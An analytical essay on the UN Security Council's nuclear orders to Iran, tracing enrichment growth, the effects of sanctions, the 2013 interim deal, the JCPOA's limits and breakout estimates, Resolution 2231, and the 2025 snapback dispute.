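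A drafter facing such an offer should limit how much enriched uranium may remain in Iran, because a fixed shipment removes a smaller share of the stock as the stock grows. The Council could have adopted the sanctions with a later starting date, as it did with Libya in 1992, and cancelled them if the uranium left Iran before that date. Iran might have rejected that as blackmail, but it would have had to choose between the exchange and the sanctions. The Vienna Group could have accepted the uranium while stating that it did not accept the Declaration's first paragraph, on the right to enrich, and that the Council's order to suspend enrichment remained in force.

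The Council noted Brazil's and Turkey's efforts in the preamble to Resolution 1929 but imposed the sanctions at once. On 28 June President Ahmadinejad said Iran would hold no talks before late August, as "punishment" for the vote, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iranian Fuel Swap Still Up for Discussion*. Iran was still preparing its answer to the nine objections.

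## Measuring whether the order worked, 2006–2013

The governments behind the Council's resolutions had three aims: to get Iran to stop enriching uranium, to hold its programme back while it refused, and eventually to reach a settlement. Each aim needs its own evidence, because an order that fails to stop enrichment may still delay new centrifuges or push a government into talks.

### Iran did not suspend enrichment

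In November 2013, more than seven years after Resolution 1696, Iran was enriching uranium at three plants, making heavy water and building the reactor at Arak. All of this was contrary to the Council's orders, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2013). One of the plants, Fordow, had not yet produced anything in June 2010, when the Council barred Iran from building new enrichment plants. It began production in December 2011.

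Reprocessing was the one banned activity that Iran did not appear to be carrying out. Iran said it had no reprocessing activities, and the agency could confirm this only at the sites it could visit.

Iran also withheld much of the access the Council had ordered. Between January 2012 and May 2013 it held ten rounds of talks with the IAEA about the alleged weapons work, without concrete results. The IAEA wanted to see a building at Parchin said to contain a large chamber for explosives tests. By its 2013 report, it believed that Iran's extensive work at the site had seriously damaged the agency's chances of verifying anything there.

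Iran kept its declared enrichment plants under IAEA inspection while defying the Council's demands. The agency had seals and cameras on the cascades and found no diversion of declared material. Because inspectors visited the plants regularly, there is an unusually good record of how much enrichment Iran carried out there in defiance of the Council.

### From 164 centrifuges to 19,466

Iran had a single cascade of 164 centrifuges when the Council adopted Resolution 1696. The table uses the IAEA's November reports from 2007 onwards. The last two columns show how much enriched uranium hexafluoride Iran had produced in total, including material it later processed further.

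| Date | Installed at Natanz | Running at Natanz | Fordow | Made to date, up to 5% | Made to date, up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | 164 (pilot plant) | 164, at intervals | – | Trace amounts | – |
| November 2007 | 2,952 | 2,952 | – | Under 100 kg | – |
| November 2008 | 3,772, with more on the way | 3,772 | – | 630 kg | – |
| November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | Under construction | 1,763 kg | – |
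| November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 | Under construction | About 3,200 kg | About 33 kg |
| November 2011 | About 8,000 | 6,208 | Installation under way | About 4,900 kg | About 75 kg |
| November 2012 | 10,414 | 9,156 | 2,784 installed, 696 running | 7,611 kg | About 233 kg |
| November 2013 | 16,428 | 8,840 | 2,710 installed, 696 running | 10,357 kg | 410 kg |

From 2007, the Natanz columns cover only the main plant. Including the 328 centrifuges in the pilot plant, the 2013 total is 19,466. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities* also gives the Fordow figures for 2012, and World Nuclear News' *Iran continues with enrichment program* also gives that year's output. The Bipartisan Policy Center gives the number of centrifuges running at Natanz in 2013.

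Iran's ability to enrich uranium grew more slowly than its number of installed centrifuges. In the year to November 2013, Iran installed almost 6,000 more centrifuges, but the number it was running fell by about 300. By that November, only half of its installed machines were enriching uranium. The main plant had 1,008 centrifuges of a newer model, the IR-2m, but they had not yet received any uranium.

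Iran's output of enriched uranium is a better guide, and it kept rising. In the last year of the table, Iran made about 2,750 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 5%, or 7.5 kg a day, up from 3.9 kg a day in early 2010. By November 2013 it held 7,154 kg, about six times the amount in the proposed fuel swap and so enough, if enriched further, for about six weapons.

Iran was more careful with the uranium enriched to 20%. It had produced 277 kg, counting only the weight of the uranium, but had converted much of it for reactor fuel and kept only 133 kg as hexafluoride. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that a weapon would require at least 155 kg, after further enrichment, and noted that people believed this amount was Israel's red line. Iran may therefore have limited this stock because it feared an attack. The Council's order set no 155 kg limit because it required Iran to stop enriching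 altogether.

### Whether sanctions slowed the programme

From November 2010, the Council's own eight-member Panel of Experts inspected seized cargo and advised governments. The panel's *Final Report* (2011) concluded that sanctions were constraining Iran's purchases and so slowing its nuclear and missile programmes. Its *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2012) was slightly more cautious, reporting slower procurement of "some critical items".

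The programme moved more slowly than Iran had planned. Iran designed one of the two halls at Natanz to hold about 25,000 centrifuges in 144 cascades. Nearly seven years after the plant opened, it was feeding uranium into 52 of those cascades. Iran had also announced ten more enrichment plants in 2010, and in 2013 the IAEA was still waiting for it to explain the announcement.

The newer centrifuges provide the best evidence that shortages caused some of this delay. Iran acquired drawings of the Pakistani P-2 design in 1994 and seems to have decided in 2002 to make parts from carbon fibre, which is lighter and stronger than the aluminium in its older machines. The IR-2m needs a carbon-fibre rotor and, experts believe, bellows of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. Member states told the UN Panel of Experts that Iran was trying to buy both materials. Meanwhile, Iran expanded by adding more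 of its old machines. Their output did not improve either, at about 1 gram a day per running machine in early 2010 and about 0.8 grams in 2013, although the IAEA warned that some of the machines it counted as running may not have been working.

The ban on importing uranium ore had much less effect because Iran already had plenty. The Panel estimated that Iran had used 15% of its uranium hexafluoride by October 2011, but it seems to have compared tonnes of gas with tonnes of uranium. Based on the IAEA's figure of 550 tonnes of gas, the share was only about 10%. The ban could have hurt a real power programme, since a single large reactor needs at least 220 tonnes of uranium a year and Iran's two mines were designed to supply 71. It did nothing to stop Iran accumulating enough uranium for several weapons.

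National export controls could also explain the shortages. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, already had lists of sensitive goods, including strong carbon fibre. The UN Panel of Experts' *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2015) describes how Hamid Reza Hashemi, an American who ran a company in Tehran, bought carbon fibre in the United States by pretending it was for gas tanks. One shipment reached Iran in 2008. According to US authorities, British officials intercepted a second, of about three tonnes, in 2009. An American court later convicted him. Both governments could have acted under their own export laws, so the case does not show that the Council's ban made the difference.

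In other cases the Council's lists did matter:

- In 2011 a Finnish manufacturer sold a frequency converter, a device that can control the speed of centrifuges, to a company in Pakistan. Finnish law required no export licence. A freight forwarder then changed the destination to a company in Tehran, but the airline refused the cargo because its customs code matched a UN list of banned items. The forwarders tried again through Dubai, where customs officers impounded it.
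- In 2012 and 2013 a German citizen bought pumps, valves and other unlisted goods for an Iranian missile manufacturer. The goods were ordinary enough to escape the control lists, but the Council had put the manufacturer on its own list in 2006, which made it illegal to supply them. When the Panel reported, his appeal was still pending.

In both cases, the UN lists covered a sale that ordinary export licensing had not. The first sale was covered because an airline checked the cargo against the lists, and the second because the lists named the buyer.

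Sabotage is the other main rival explanation. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds. The number of machines running there fell from 4,920 in mid-2009 to 3,772 in January 2010, and outside analysts thought the worm might have destroyed about 1,000. The old centrifuges also often broke on their own, so sabotage may not explain the whole fall. Assassins also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012.

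The timing suggests that sanctions, export controls, breakdowns and sabotage affected different parts of the programme. After the Council banned the sale of centrifuge parts in December 2006, Iran went from two small pilot cascades to 3,772 running machines in under two years, so the ban did little to stop the first expansion. Growth then stalled until 2010. Breakdowns and sabotage explain this better than the ban, which was already in force during the earlier expansion. Sanctions and export controls probably delayed the newer centrifuges, but the evidence does not show by how many years.

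### The economy and two sets of sanctions

The Council never banned Iranian oil, but the United States and the European Union imposed much harsher sanctions of their own. The most damaging came in 2012, when the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank and the EU stopped buying Iranian oil.

Comparing the two periods roughly separates the effects of the UN sanctions from those of the 2012 measures. By 2010 Iran had been under UN sanctions for more than three years, and trade had held up well. The UN Panel of Experts recorded in 2011 that Iran's merchandise trade was worth nearly $130 billion in 2009 and that EU exports of machinery and transport equipment to Iran rose 13% between 2006 and 2010. After the 2012 measures, oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to a little over 1 million in 2013. The rial lost about half its open-market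 value in a year, the economy went into a two-year recession and inflation rose to around 40%.

The interim deal of November 2013 allows a second comparison, because it relaxed some American and European sanctions but left those of the UN fully in force. By April 2015 Iran had received $10.43 billion in instalments, and President Rouhani said that growth had returned to 4% a year. If the UN sanctions had caused most of the damage, the economy should not have recovered while they were still in place.

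Neither comparison isolates the effect of sanctions. Iran cut long-standing consumer subsidies in 2010, which raised prices, and the new government of 2013 changed economic policy at about the time sanctions eased. The UN Panel of Experts found it hard to separate the effects of UN sanctions, national sanctions and Iran's own policies. The dates still support a fairly confident conclusion about oil and banking, where the national measures were much stronger, but they are weaker evidence about the Council's indirect role.

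That role may have been considerable. In the preamble to Resolution 1929, the Council noted a possible connection between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear work, and called for vigilance over transactions with Iranian banks, including the central bank. Both passages helped governments present an oil embargo as support for a UN policy, though neither authorised one. But several states that applied only the Council's sanctions complained to the Panel that the unilateral ones were damaging trade that the Council allowed.

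### Why Iran came to terms

According to UN Security Council records, the Panel's coordinator told the sanctions committee in June 2012 that the measures had made procurement more expensive but had not yet compelled Iran to accept a negotiated solution. Iran accepted the interim deal seventeen months later.

Economic pressure was probably one of the main reasons. Iranian officials played down the sanctions in 2011, but in February 2012 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, called them "painful and crippling". Voters then elected Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief. Iran had also nearly stopped expanding its enrichment capacity before it signed any agreement. *Iran Putting Brakes on Nuclear Expansion Under Rouhani* (Dahl, 2013) reported that Iran had added only four older centrifuges at Natanz since August, and no newer ones.

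The Panel concluded in 2015 that states' commitment to the UN sanctions had "exerted a definite influence in reaching the negotiated result". That is plausible, but the Panel was judging a system it was part of, and it had twice said that the effects were hard to measure.

The six powers had also changed their position. In 2006, when Iran had 164 centrifuges, the Council demanded a complete halt to enrichment. Under the interim deal, Iran stopped enriching above 5%, but the IAEA reported that production below that level continued at much the same rate. Critics of the order can fairly say that its sponsors ended up negotiating over limited enrichment under inspection, which Iran had proposed in March 2005, when its programme was far smaller. Defenders can answer that Iran's 2005 offer would have let the programme grow in stages, and that without pressure Iran might not have limited enrichment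 to 5%.

### Did defiance weaken the Council?

Iran openly refused to comply. It built Fordow, tested missiles and exported arms, yet the Council adopted no new round of sanctions after June 2010. The Council's sanctions committee did penalise individual offenders. The UN Panel of Experts noted, for example, that in 2012 the committee added Yas Air, an Iranian cargo airline, to its sanctions list for carrying arms to Syria. In 2015, Iran still denied the legitimacy of the Council's provisions on matters that the interim deal did not cover. Iran also had support from other states. In August 2012 it hosted the Non-Aligned Movement summit, where leaders again affirmed every state's right to peaceful nuclear energy.

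Other governments' enforcement was patchy. The UN Panel of Experts found in 2012 that about 60% of UN members had not reported on how they were applying Resolution 1929. Iran Watch's *Two Years After Resolution 1929, Tightening Enforcement of UN Sanctions Against Iran*, which reproduces an American fact sheet, counts reports from 95 states, a little under half the membership. Some states that wanted to comply did not know how. The Council had required them to make their companies exercise "vigilance" in dealings with Iran, but governments had no common understanding of what this meant. Some required permission for each large payment, while others only supervised business in general.

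Iran's main shipping company took advantage of such vagueness. After the Council first mentioned it in March 2008, the company and its affiliates renamed ships more than 150 times and reflagged more than 90 vessels. By April 2012, fewer than 10 of over 130 ships still had "Iran" in their names. The Panel noted that these changes were not illegal in themselves, but they made the ships much harder to monitor.

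The committee that supervised the sanctions often could not agree on a response. When the Panel examined an Iranian satellite launch in 2011, three of the Panel's eight members disagreed that it was related to missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. In 2013 the United Nations reported a similar split on the committee over other Iranian launches. By that September, the committee had not approved any of the Panel's latest recommendations (UN Security Council, 2013). A state seized carbon fibre bound for Iran in December 2012, and the committee was still considering its response in March 2014 (UN Security Council, 2014).

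Even so, many governments obeyed the Council, including some that had not voted for its decision. In March 2011 Turkey, which had voted against Resolution 1929, stopped a Yas Air cargo plane bound for Syria, seized 19 crates of weapons and ammunition, and reported the case to the committee. The Panel singled out Turkey for its cooperation. When Iran offered arms to the Lebanese army in 2014, Lebanon, which had abstained on the resolution, asked the Panel whether it could accept them, and the Panel advised that it could not.

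Businesses often went further than the law required. Maersk, Hapag-Lloyd and CMA CGM, three of the largest shipping companies, cut back or stopped shipments through Iranian ports in 2011 and 2012. Many of these businesses probably feared American penalties and the loss of insurance more than they respected the Council, so their caution is weaker evidence of its authority than Turkey's seizure is.

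There is therefore much better evidence that defiance weakened the Council's influence over Iran than over other states. The Council could not make a determined government give up a programme it valued, but it could still change what Turkey and Lebanon did when complying required them to give up fairly little. Its own members posed a greater danger to its authority, because they kept demanding a suspension for years after some of them had begun negotiating for less.

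### Recognising failure early

Several signs of trouble were visible well before 2013:

- **The activity outgrew the sanctions.** By November 2007, less than a year after the first sanctions, Iran was running 2,952 centrifuges at its main plant.
- **New measures took longer to agree.** Three months separated the first two rounds of sanctions, eleven the next two and twenty-seven the last two, while the votes in favour fell from 15 to 12.
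- **The sponsors accepted partial steps.** The fuel swap they backed in October 2009 would have let Iran keep enriching.
- **The pressure moved elsewhere.** By 2012 the sanctions that hurt Iran most came from Washington and Brussels, so the Council had lost control over what Iran would gain by complying.

A drafter could make the first sign harder to ignore by asking inspectors to report the number of centrifuges running and their monthly output against a fixed baseline, and by setting a date on which the Council must review the order. Installed centrifuges are easier to count, but the 2013 figures show that their number can rise by thousands while the number in use falls.

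A lack of reports from member states is harder to interpret. In the year to June 2015, the UN Panel of Experts received no new reports of violations, although the press carried many stories about Iranian arms shipments. The Panel could not tell whether Iran was buying less for its nuclear programme or governments were withholding reports to protect the talks. Some governments may also have been unsure of the rules, since the United Nations had noted in 2014 that certain states doubted whether the resolutions were still in force. In late 2015, shortly before it was due to close, the committee was considering a reported missile launch and alleged breaches of the arms embargo and travel ban, according to Security Council Report's *December 2015 Monthly Forecast* (2015). If the Council had required every state to report regularly, even when it had nothing to declare, it could at least have distinguished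 states that had found no violations from those that had not looked.

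## Settling without deciding the right: the 2013 interim deal, the JCPOA and Resolution 2231

When Iran and the six powers met in Geneva in November 2013, Iran wanted them to acknowledge a right to enrich uranium, and the United States denied that the NPT contained one. This disagreement had blocked a deal earlier that month, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. In *Secretary of State John Kerry's Interview with Kim Ghattas of the BBC* (2013), reproduced by Iran Watch, Kerry said on 11 November that "four or five different formulations of a particular concept" had separated the two sides, but he did not name the concept. The two sides agreed an interim deal on 24 November and a full settlement in July 2015, and neither Iran nor the United States gave up its position on the right.

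### One text, two readings

The *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), agreed between Iran and six powers (the E3/EU+3, or P5+1 in American usage), states in its preamble that a final settlement would enable Iran to "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy" for peaceful purposes and in conformity with the NPT. It then states that the settlement would involve "a mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits and transparency measures". The parties used the word "right" here for nuclear energy but not for enrichment. Both sentences are conditional, and the parties added that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

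Kerry gave reporters the American interpretation the same night. "This first step does not say that Iran has a right to enrichment," he said, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Secretary Kerry's Remarks After P5+1 Talks in Geneva* (2013). He saw no such right "within the four corners of the NPT" and said that enrichment could come only by mutual agreement, if at all. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on First Step Agreement*, an official also said that the United States did not recognise an Iranian right to enrich. Kerry weakened his case by claiming that the Security Council had found Iran in breach of the NPT, because the Council had never made that finding.

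Iran's reading came from its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, who had argued its case before the Council in 2006. In the week of the deal he appeared to indicate that the text need not guarantee the right explicitly, because readers would understand it to be there, as VOA reported. On that reading, the parties had settled that Iran would have an enrichment programme and still had to define its size together. Kerry seems to have expected this, because he dismissed in advance any "interpretive comments" others might make.

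The American reading is closer to the wording, since the parties tied the right to nuclear energy in general, but Iran's better reflects what the six had accepted. The parties listed the scope, level, capacity and location of enrichment, the stocks, and the duration of the limits as matters they still had to agree. It would be odd to negotiate these details if Iran might not be allowed to enrich at all. MEMRI, an American research group that follows Middle Eastern media, concluded that Washington had accepted Iran's position. It quoted Wendy Sherman, an American under secretary of state, who in February 2014 called zero enrichment "an unrealistic demand". By then, the United States had largely accepted that Iran would enrich uranium but refused to call it a right.

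For the first six months, Iran agreed to stop enriching above 5%. It would keep half of its 20% uranium as oxide for reactor fuel and dilute the rest. It would not add centrifuges or start the idle ones. It could keep enriching up to 5%, but once a conversion line was ready it would turn the new output into oxide, which centrifuges cannot use. In return, the six powers would suspend some American and European sanctions. The White House valued this relief at no more than $6–7 billion and expected the remaining oil sanctions to cost Iran about $30 billion over the same period.

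### Heller's question

On the day of the deal, Kevin Jon Heller asked on Opinio Juris why it was not void from the outset. The Council had ordered Iran in Resolution 1737 to suspend all enrichment, and now six governments had agreed to terms under which Iran would continue enriching. They could not rely on the June 2006 offer that the Council had endorsed, because it also required a suspension while talks lasted. Heller supported the deal, but he wondered why the permanent members thought they could ignore orders they had helped to write, and whether the views of the other ten members mattered at all.

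Heller's readers offered several answers. One suggested that the deal could be read as taking effect only after a new Council resolution, since the parties had promised to address the existing ones. Heller replied that the parties had placed that step after the initial measures and before the final settlement. He was right about the text, and the parties carried out the deal without waiting for the Council.

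Another reader pointed out that in Resolution 1737 the Council had welcomed efforts towards "a negotiated solution". But the same reader doubted whether an interim deal counted as a solution, and welcoming those efforts did not lift the Council's order to suspend enrichment.

A third suggestion was that there was no valid order for the deal to violate, because the Council had never found a threat to the peace. The commenter who made it added that Iran could not trade away an inalienable right, a claim that would cast doubt on the limits Iran had just accepted. It seems likely that the Council did make the finding implicitly, in which case the suggestion fails.

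Marko gives a better answer, which is that Article 103 suspends a conflicting agreement without voiding it. But he thought nobody could implement the interim deal until the Council approved it, and the Council did not act until July 2015.

The deal's wording suggests a simpler explanation, that the six powers never promised to let Iran enrich. Both sides described their steps as "voluntary measures", and the enrichment clause reads: "Iran announces that it will not enrich uranium over 5%". A banned driver who promises to stay under 50 kilometres an hour does not gain permission to drive. Iran could have kept its promises and obeyed the Council by switching off every centrifuge, so the deal did not strictly conflict with the Council's demands.

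The 2013 interim deal's statement that Iran "will continue its safeguarded R&D practices", including its research on enrichment, is harder to explain this way, because the Council had expressly included research in the suspension. The five permanent members had agreed to a text that described a breach of their own order as part of the plan. Even so, the statement records what Iran intended to do and does not oblige the six powers to allow it.

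The six also offered nothing that only the Council could grant, and the Council's sanctions stayed in force. They promised no new UN nuclear sanctions, a promise that any permanent member could keep by using its veto.

The answer to Heller's question, awkward for both sides, is that the interim deal was not void, but the order still bound Iran until the Council changed it. Each day of enrichment under the deal therefore remained a breach. The permanent members had agreed not to punish the breach, but they could not excuse it by themselves, because a resolution needs nine votes and so the support of at least four elected members. A lawyer quoted in the comments on Joyner's post at Arms Control Law argued similarly that the United States alone could not permit Iran to violate the resolutions, and that France might veto a US attempt to repeal them.

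American officials acknowledged to reporters that there could be no final settlement without dealing with the resolutions, and presented this as something Iran would have to do. The parties had written only of "addressing" the resolutions, without specifying who would do it, and the Council eventually did so itself.

### What Iran accepted in 2015

In November 2014 the negotiators extended the talks, giving themselves four more months to reach a political agreement, according to The Iran Primer (2014). They concluded the JCPOA on 14 July 2015, and its text is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. The table compares the JCPOA's main limits on enrichment with the IAEA's figures for November 2013. The IR-1 is Iran's first-generation centrifuge.

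| Subject | Limit in the JCPOA | Duration | November 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years | Up to 20% |
| Stock | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 3.67%, or the equivalent | 15 years | 7,154 kg enriched up to 5% |
| Main plant at Natanz | 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges | 10 years | 16,428 centrifuges installed, 8,840 running |
| Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years | 2,710 centrifuges installed, 696 running |
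| Research using uranium | Four newer models only, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 years | No agreed limit |

Most of these periods began on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. The ten-year limits were therefore due to end in January 2026 and the fifteen-year limits in January 2031.

Iran stored its surplus centrifuges at Natanz under IAEA monitoring and did not have to destroy them. At Fordow, 1,044 centrifuges stayed in place, some to make stable isotopes and the rest idle. Iran would either dilute its surplus enriched uranium or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. The IAEA would monitor centrifuge rotors and bellows for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25, which would make it harder to supply a secret plant.

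The JCPOA's limits on research were easier to police than the Council's blanket ban because they specified which centrifuge models Iran could test and how many machines it could use, which inspectors could check by counting.

### How the limits lengthened breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. At the UN Security Council's *7488th meeting* (2015), the American ambassador, Samantha Power, said the JCPOA would lengthen Iran's breakout time from 2–3 months to one year. A rough calculation supports her claim, assuming that 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% is enough for a bomb.

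1. In the year to November 2013, Iran made about 2,750 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride, containing some 1,860 kg of uranium, with about 9,000 running centrifuges. At 3.5% enrichment and 0.3% waste, each kilogram of uranium takes 4.34 SWU, so each centrifuge did about 0.9 SWU of work a year.
2. In November 2013, Iran had ample 3.5% uranium to use as feed. Turning it into 25 kg of 90% uranium takes about 1,350 SWU. The 9,536 centrifuges then running could do that in 57 days.
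3. Under the JCPOA, 300 kg of hexafluoride contains 203 kg of uranium, enough for only about 7 kg at 90%, so Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium. Producing all 25 kg from natural uranium takes 4,822 SWU. The permitted stock already contains 944 SWU of work, leaving 3,878. With 5,060 centrifuges, that would take about ten months.

Both results leave out the time needed to reconfigure the cascades, which would bring them closer to Power's figures.

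The calculation also shows why the negotiators needed both limits. Breakout would have taken about three and a half months if Iran had cut its centrifuges to 5,060 but kept its old stock, and about five and a half months if it had cut the stock to 300 kg but kept all 9,536 centrifuges running.

These estimates assume that Iran uses only the permitted machines and does not reinstall those in storage. They also leave out the work of turning the uranium into a weapon. The ten months would shrink once the limit on centrifuges ended, because doubling enrichment capacity would halve that time even if the stock stayed at 300 kg.

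### What the Council decided in Resolution 2231

All fifteen members of the Council sponsored Resolution 2231 and voted for it on 20 July 2015. The provisions of the six earlier resolutions would terminate without another vote as soon as the Council received an IAEA report confirming Iran's first steps. Under the exit clause of Resolution 1737, a permanent member could probably have vetoed relief even after Iran had complied. By giving up that option, the sponsors gave Iran a much firmer incentive to act.

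The IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board of Governors on 15 December 2015* (2015) used the same trigger to end twelve earlier Board resolutions, including the non-compliance finding of September 2005 and the referral of February 2006. Neither the Board nor the Security Council declared that its earlier decisions had been wrong. Termination ended Iran's duties from that day on, so it did not settle whether Iran had been entitled to ignore them before.

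From 20 July 2015 to 16 January 2016, the Council's position was somewhat inconsistent, because it had endorsed a plan for 5,060 centrifuges while its order to suspend all enrichment remained in force. The drafters had considered this interval. They exempted foreign suppliers who helped Iran convert Fordow, export its surplus uranium or rebuild the Arak reactor, and they let the sanctions committee approve other preparations case by case. But they wrote no general exemption for Iran's own enrichment.

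The Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, but it used weaker language for the JCPOA's limits. Resolution 2231 "endorses" the JCPOA and "urges its full implementation", whereas it "decides" under Article 41 to terminate the earlier resolutions. The drafters plainly knew the difference, because in a single sub-paragraph on the restrictions replacing the old sanctions, they wrote that states "shall comply" with some items and "are called upon to comply" with others. Under the test in the Namibia opinion, this wording is strong evidence that the Council did not make the 3.67% enrichment limit binding under Article 25.

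The better reading of Resolution 2231 is that from January 2016 Iran had no Charter duty to limit enrichment. The parties to the JCPOA had called their nuclear measures "voluntary". Some Council members nevertheless spoke as if the resolution had made those measures binding. New Zealand's foreign minister said the Council was giving the agreement "international legal force", and the French ambassador called it "robust and binding". The preamble also recalled that Article 25 obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, but that duty covers only what the Council actually decided. Iran still had to cooperate with the IAEA, because the Council reaffirmed that it "shall cooperate fully" in resolving outstanding issues.

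Since 2003, Iran had wanted wording that described its commitments as voluntary. This time the sponsors accepted it at less risk, because they could bring back the old resolutions if Iran broke its promises.

### The no-precedent clause

In paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231, the Council decided that the JCPOA's provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents" for any other state, for principles of international law or for rights and obligations under the NPT. The parties had written almost the same clause into the JCPOA. Under paragraph 24, the Council's decision stays in effect even if the earlier resolutions return.

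The clause protects both sides. Another government cannot cite the JCPOA as proof that the NPT includes a right to enrich, and the United States cannot cite it as proof that Article IV allows a limit of 3.67% or that every state with centrifuges must accept the same inspections. Without the clause, countries outside the dispute would have had a reason to oppose the deal, since Iran's limits might later have been applied to them.

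Paragraph 27 also weakens one argument against Iran. Lawyers who doubt that the right to enrich is non-negotiable can point out that Iran itself negotiated limits on it, but the paragraph makes the JCPOA poor evidence for any general rule. The Emirati promise of 2009 is better evidence for their argument because the paragraph does not cover it.

Governments could still learn from the deal despite paragraph 27. Any state that wanted centrifuges could see that Iran had kept some of its own after defying the Council for years. The deal's inspections were also a model that states could copy if they feared such a programme.

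### Did the Council concede the right?

Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said after the vote that the Council had confirmed Iran's "inalienable right" to a peaceful nuclear programme, "including to enrich uranium". Iran's ambassador, Gholamali Khoshroo, agreed that the settlement recognised this right. He added that the order to suspend enrichment had always been wrong, because the NPT review conferences of 2000 and 2010 had concluded that others must respect each state's choices about its fuel cycle.

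Little in Resolution 2231 or the members' speeches suggests that the Council conceded a right to enrich. In the preamble, the Council recalled the right to peaceful nuclear energy, much as it had in 2006, and again left out the word "inalienable" and any mention of enrichment. All fifteen members spoke, and several affirmed a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but only Russia said that it covered enrichment. China's ambassador said that Iran "has been given" the right to peaceful uses, wording that fits poorly with a right Iran had always held. In paragraph 27, the Council also denied that the deal set any precedent for rights under the NPT, which would make little sense if it had meant to interpret the treaty in Iran's favour.

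A second interpretation is that the Council permitted Iran to enrich without conceding a right to do so. This fits the American statements of 2013 and paragraph 27, but "permitted" is not quite accurate, because what the Council did was lift a prohibition. Once the prohibition ended, Iran needed no permission, since the NPT does not mention enrichment. Enriching to 5% would therefore break Iran's promise to the six powers to stay within 3.67%, whereas it would have broken the law if the Council had issued a permit with that limit.

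The operative paragraphs best fit a third interpretation, that the Council traded its demand for a suspension for limits that inspectors could verify, and could restore the demand if the bargain failed. The Council's concessions took effect only after the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had acted. This interpretation explains why the Council could set aside an order it had repeated for nine years without admitting a mistake. It had always presented the suspension as a way to build confidence, and in Resolution 2231 it affirmed that full implementation of the JCPOA would also help build confidence.

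Calling the settlement a trade understates Iran's gain. The parties agreed that successful implementation would enable Iran "to fully enjoy" its right to nuclear energy, and that its programme would then be treated like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state. Since some of those states enrich uranium, the six powers had accepted in practice that Iran could do so indefinitely. They had also offered equal treatment in 2008, but only if Iran first suspended enrichment.

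### What the ambiguity bought and what it left open

Diplomats call this kind of wording constructive ambiguity. Parties that cannot agree on a single meaning choose words that each can interpret in its own way. The ambiguity let both governments defend the deal at home. Kerry could tell a sceptical Congress that the United States had recognised no right to enrich, while Iran could claim that its centrifuges kept running because it had that right.

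Under the JCPOA, Iran cut its centrifuges by about two thirds and, by Power's figures, its stock of enriched uranium by 98%. Until July 2019, official reports and statements indicated that Iran was keeping its commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the negotiators had first insisted on settling the meaning of Article IV, they would probably have reached no agreement, as the failed talks of 2005 suggest.

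The parties left open what would follow the JCPOA's limits. In the preface, Iran "envisions" a gradual move to a commercial enrichment programme, while the six powers "envision" growing confidence in Iran's intentions. The six did not endorse Iran's plan or say how large a programme they would tolerate after 2031.

Resolution 2231 was also due to expire before some of the JCPOA's limits on enrichment did. The JCPOA took effect in October 2015, and the resolution was to end ten years later. If all went well, the Council would end its consideration of the issue in October 2025, about three months before the centrifuge limit ended and more than five years before Iran could enrich above 3.67%. No Council resolution would have backed Iran's promises during those years.

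The parties also named no impartial judge of compliance. They set up a joint commission to monitor the deal, but the Congressional Research Service explains that it did not determine whether Iran was complying and that each government decided for itself. An advisory board could give an opinion on a dispute, but the opinion was not binding.

The lawfulness of the original orders also remained unsettled. Khoshroo told the Council that it had placed "unjustifiable sanctions" on Iran for exercising its rights, and that Iran could neither accept nor forget this. The sponsors credited the sanctions with bringing Iran to negotiate. This disagreement mattered little while the orders were not in force, but the Council had kept a way to restore them, and Iran had never accepted that they were valid.

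## Restoring the order: the snapback mechanism and the dispute over it

When the Council agreed in 2015 to terminate the six resolutions, it let any single participant in the JCPOA start a process that would bring them back. France, Germany and the United Kingdom did so on 28 August 2025. Since then the Council's members have disagreed about whether Iran is required to suspend enrichment.

### From notice to automatic return

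Paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231 set out the procedure, known as snapback. The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Snapback starts when a state taking part in the JCPOA notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal. The remaining steps follow a timetable and do not require the state to prove a breach or the Council to find one.

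| Step in Resolution 2231 | Time limit | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A participant notifies the Council | None | 28 August: the E3 send their notice |
| A member submits a draft resolution to keep the old resolutions terminated; if nobody does, the Council's president must | 10 days | 8 September: South Korea submits it as president |
| The Council votes on the draft | 30 days from the notice | 19 September: 4 in favour, 9 against, 2 abstaining |
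| Unless the Council adopts the draft, the old resolutions apply again | Midnight GMT after the thirtieth day | 27 September, 8 p.m. in New York |

The E3 date the return to 28 September and the United States to 27 September because of the time difference. The complaining state can stop the process by telling the Council within the thirty days that the issue has been resolved.

A permanent member can normally use its veto to block sanctions, but under paragraph 11 it can use its veto to restore them, because the Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief. The United States, the United Kingdom or France could each restore the old resolutions alone, and Russia and China, which had accepted this when they voted for Resolution 2231, could not stop them. To guard against delay, the drafters also provided that the old resolutions return if the Council never votes.

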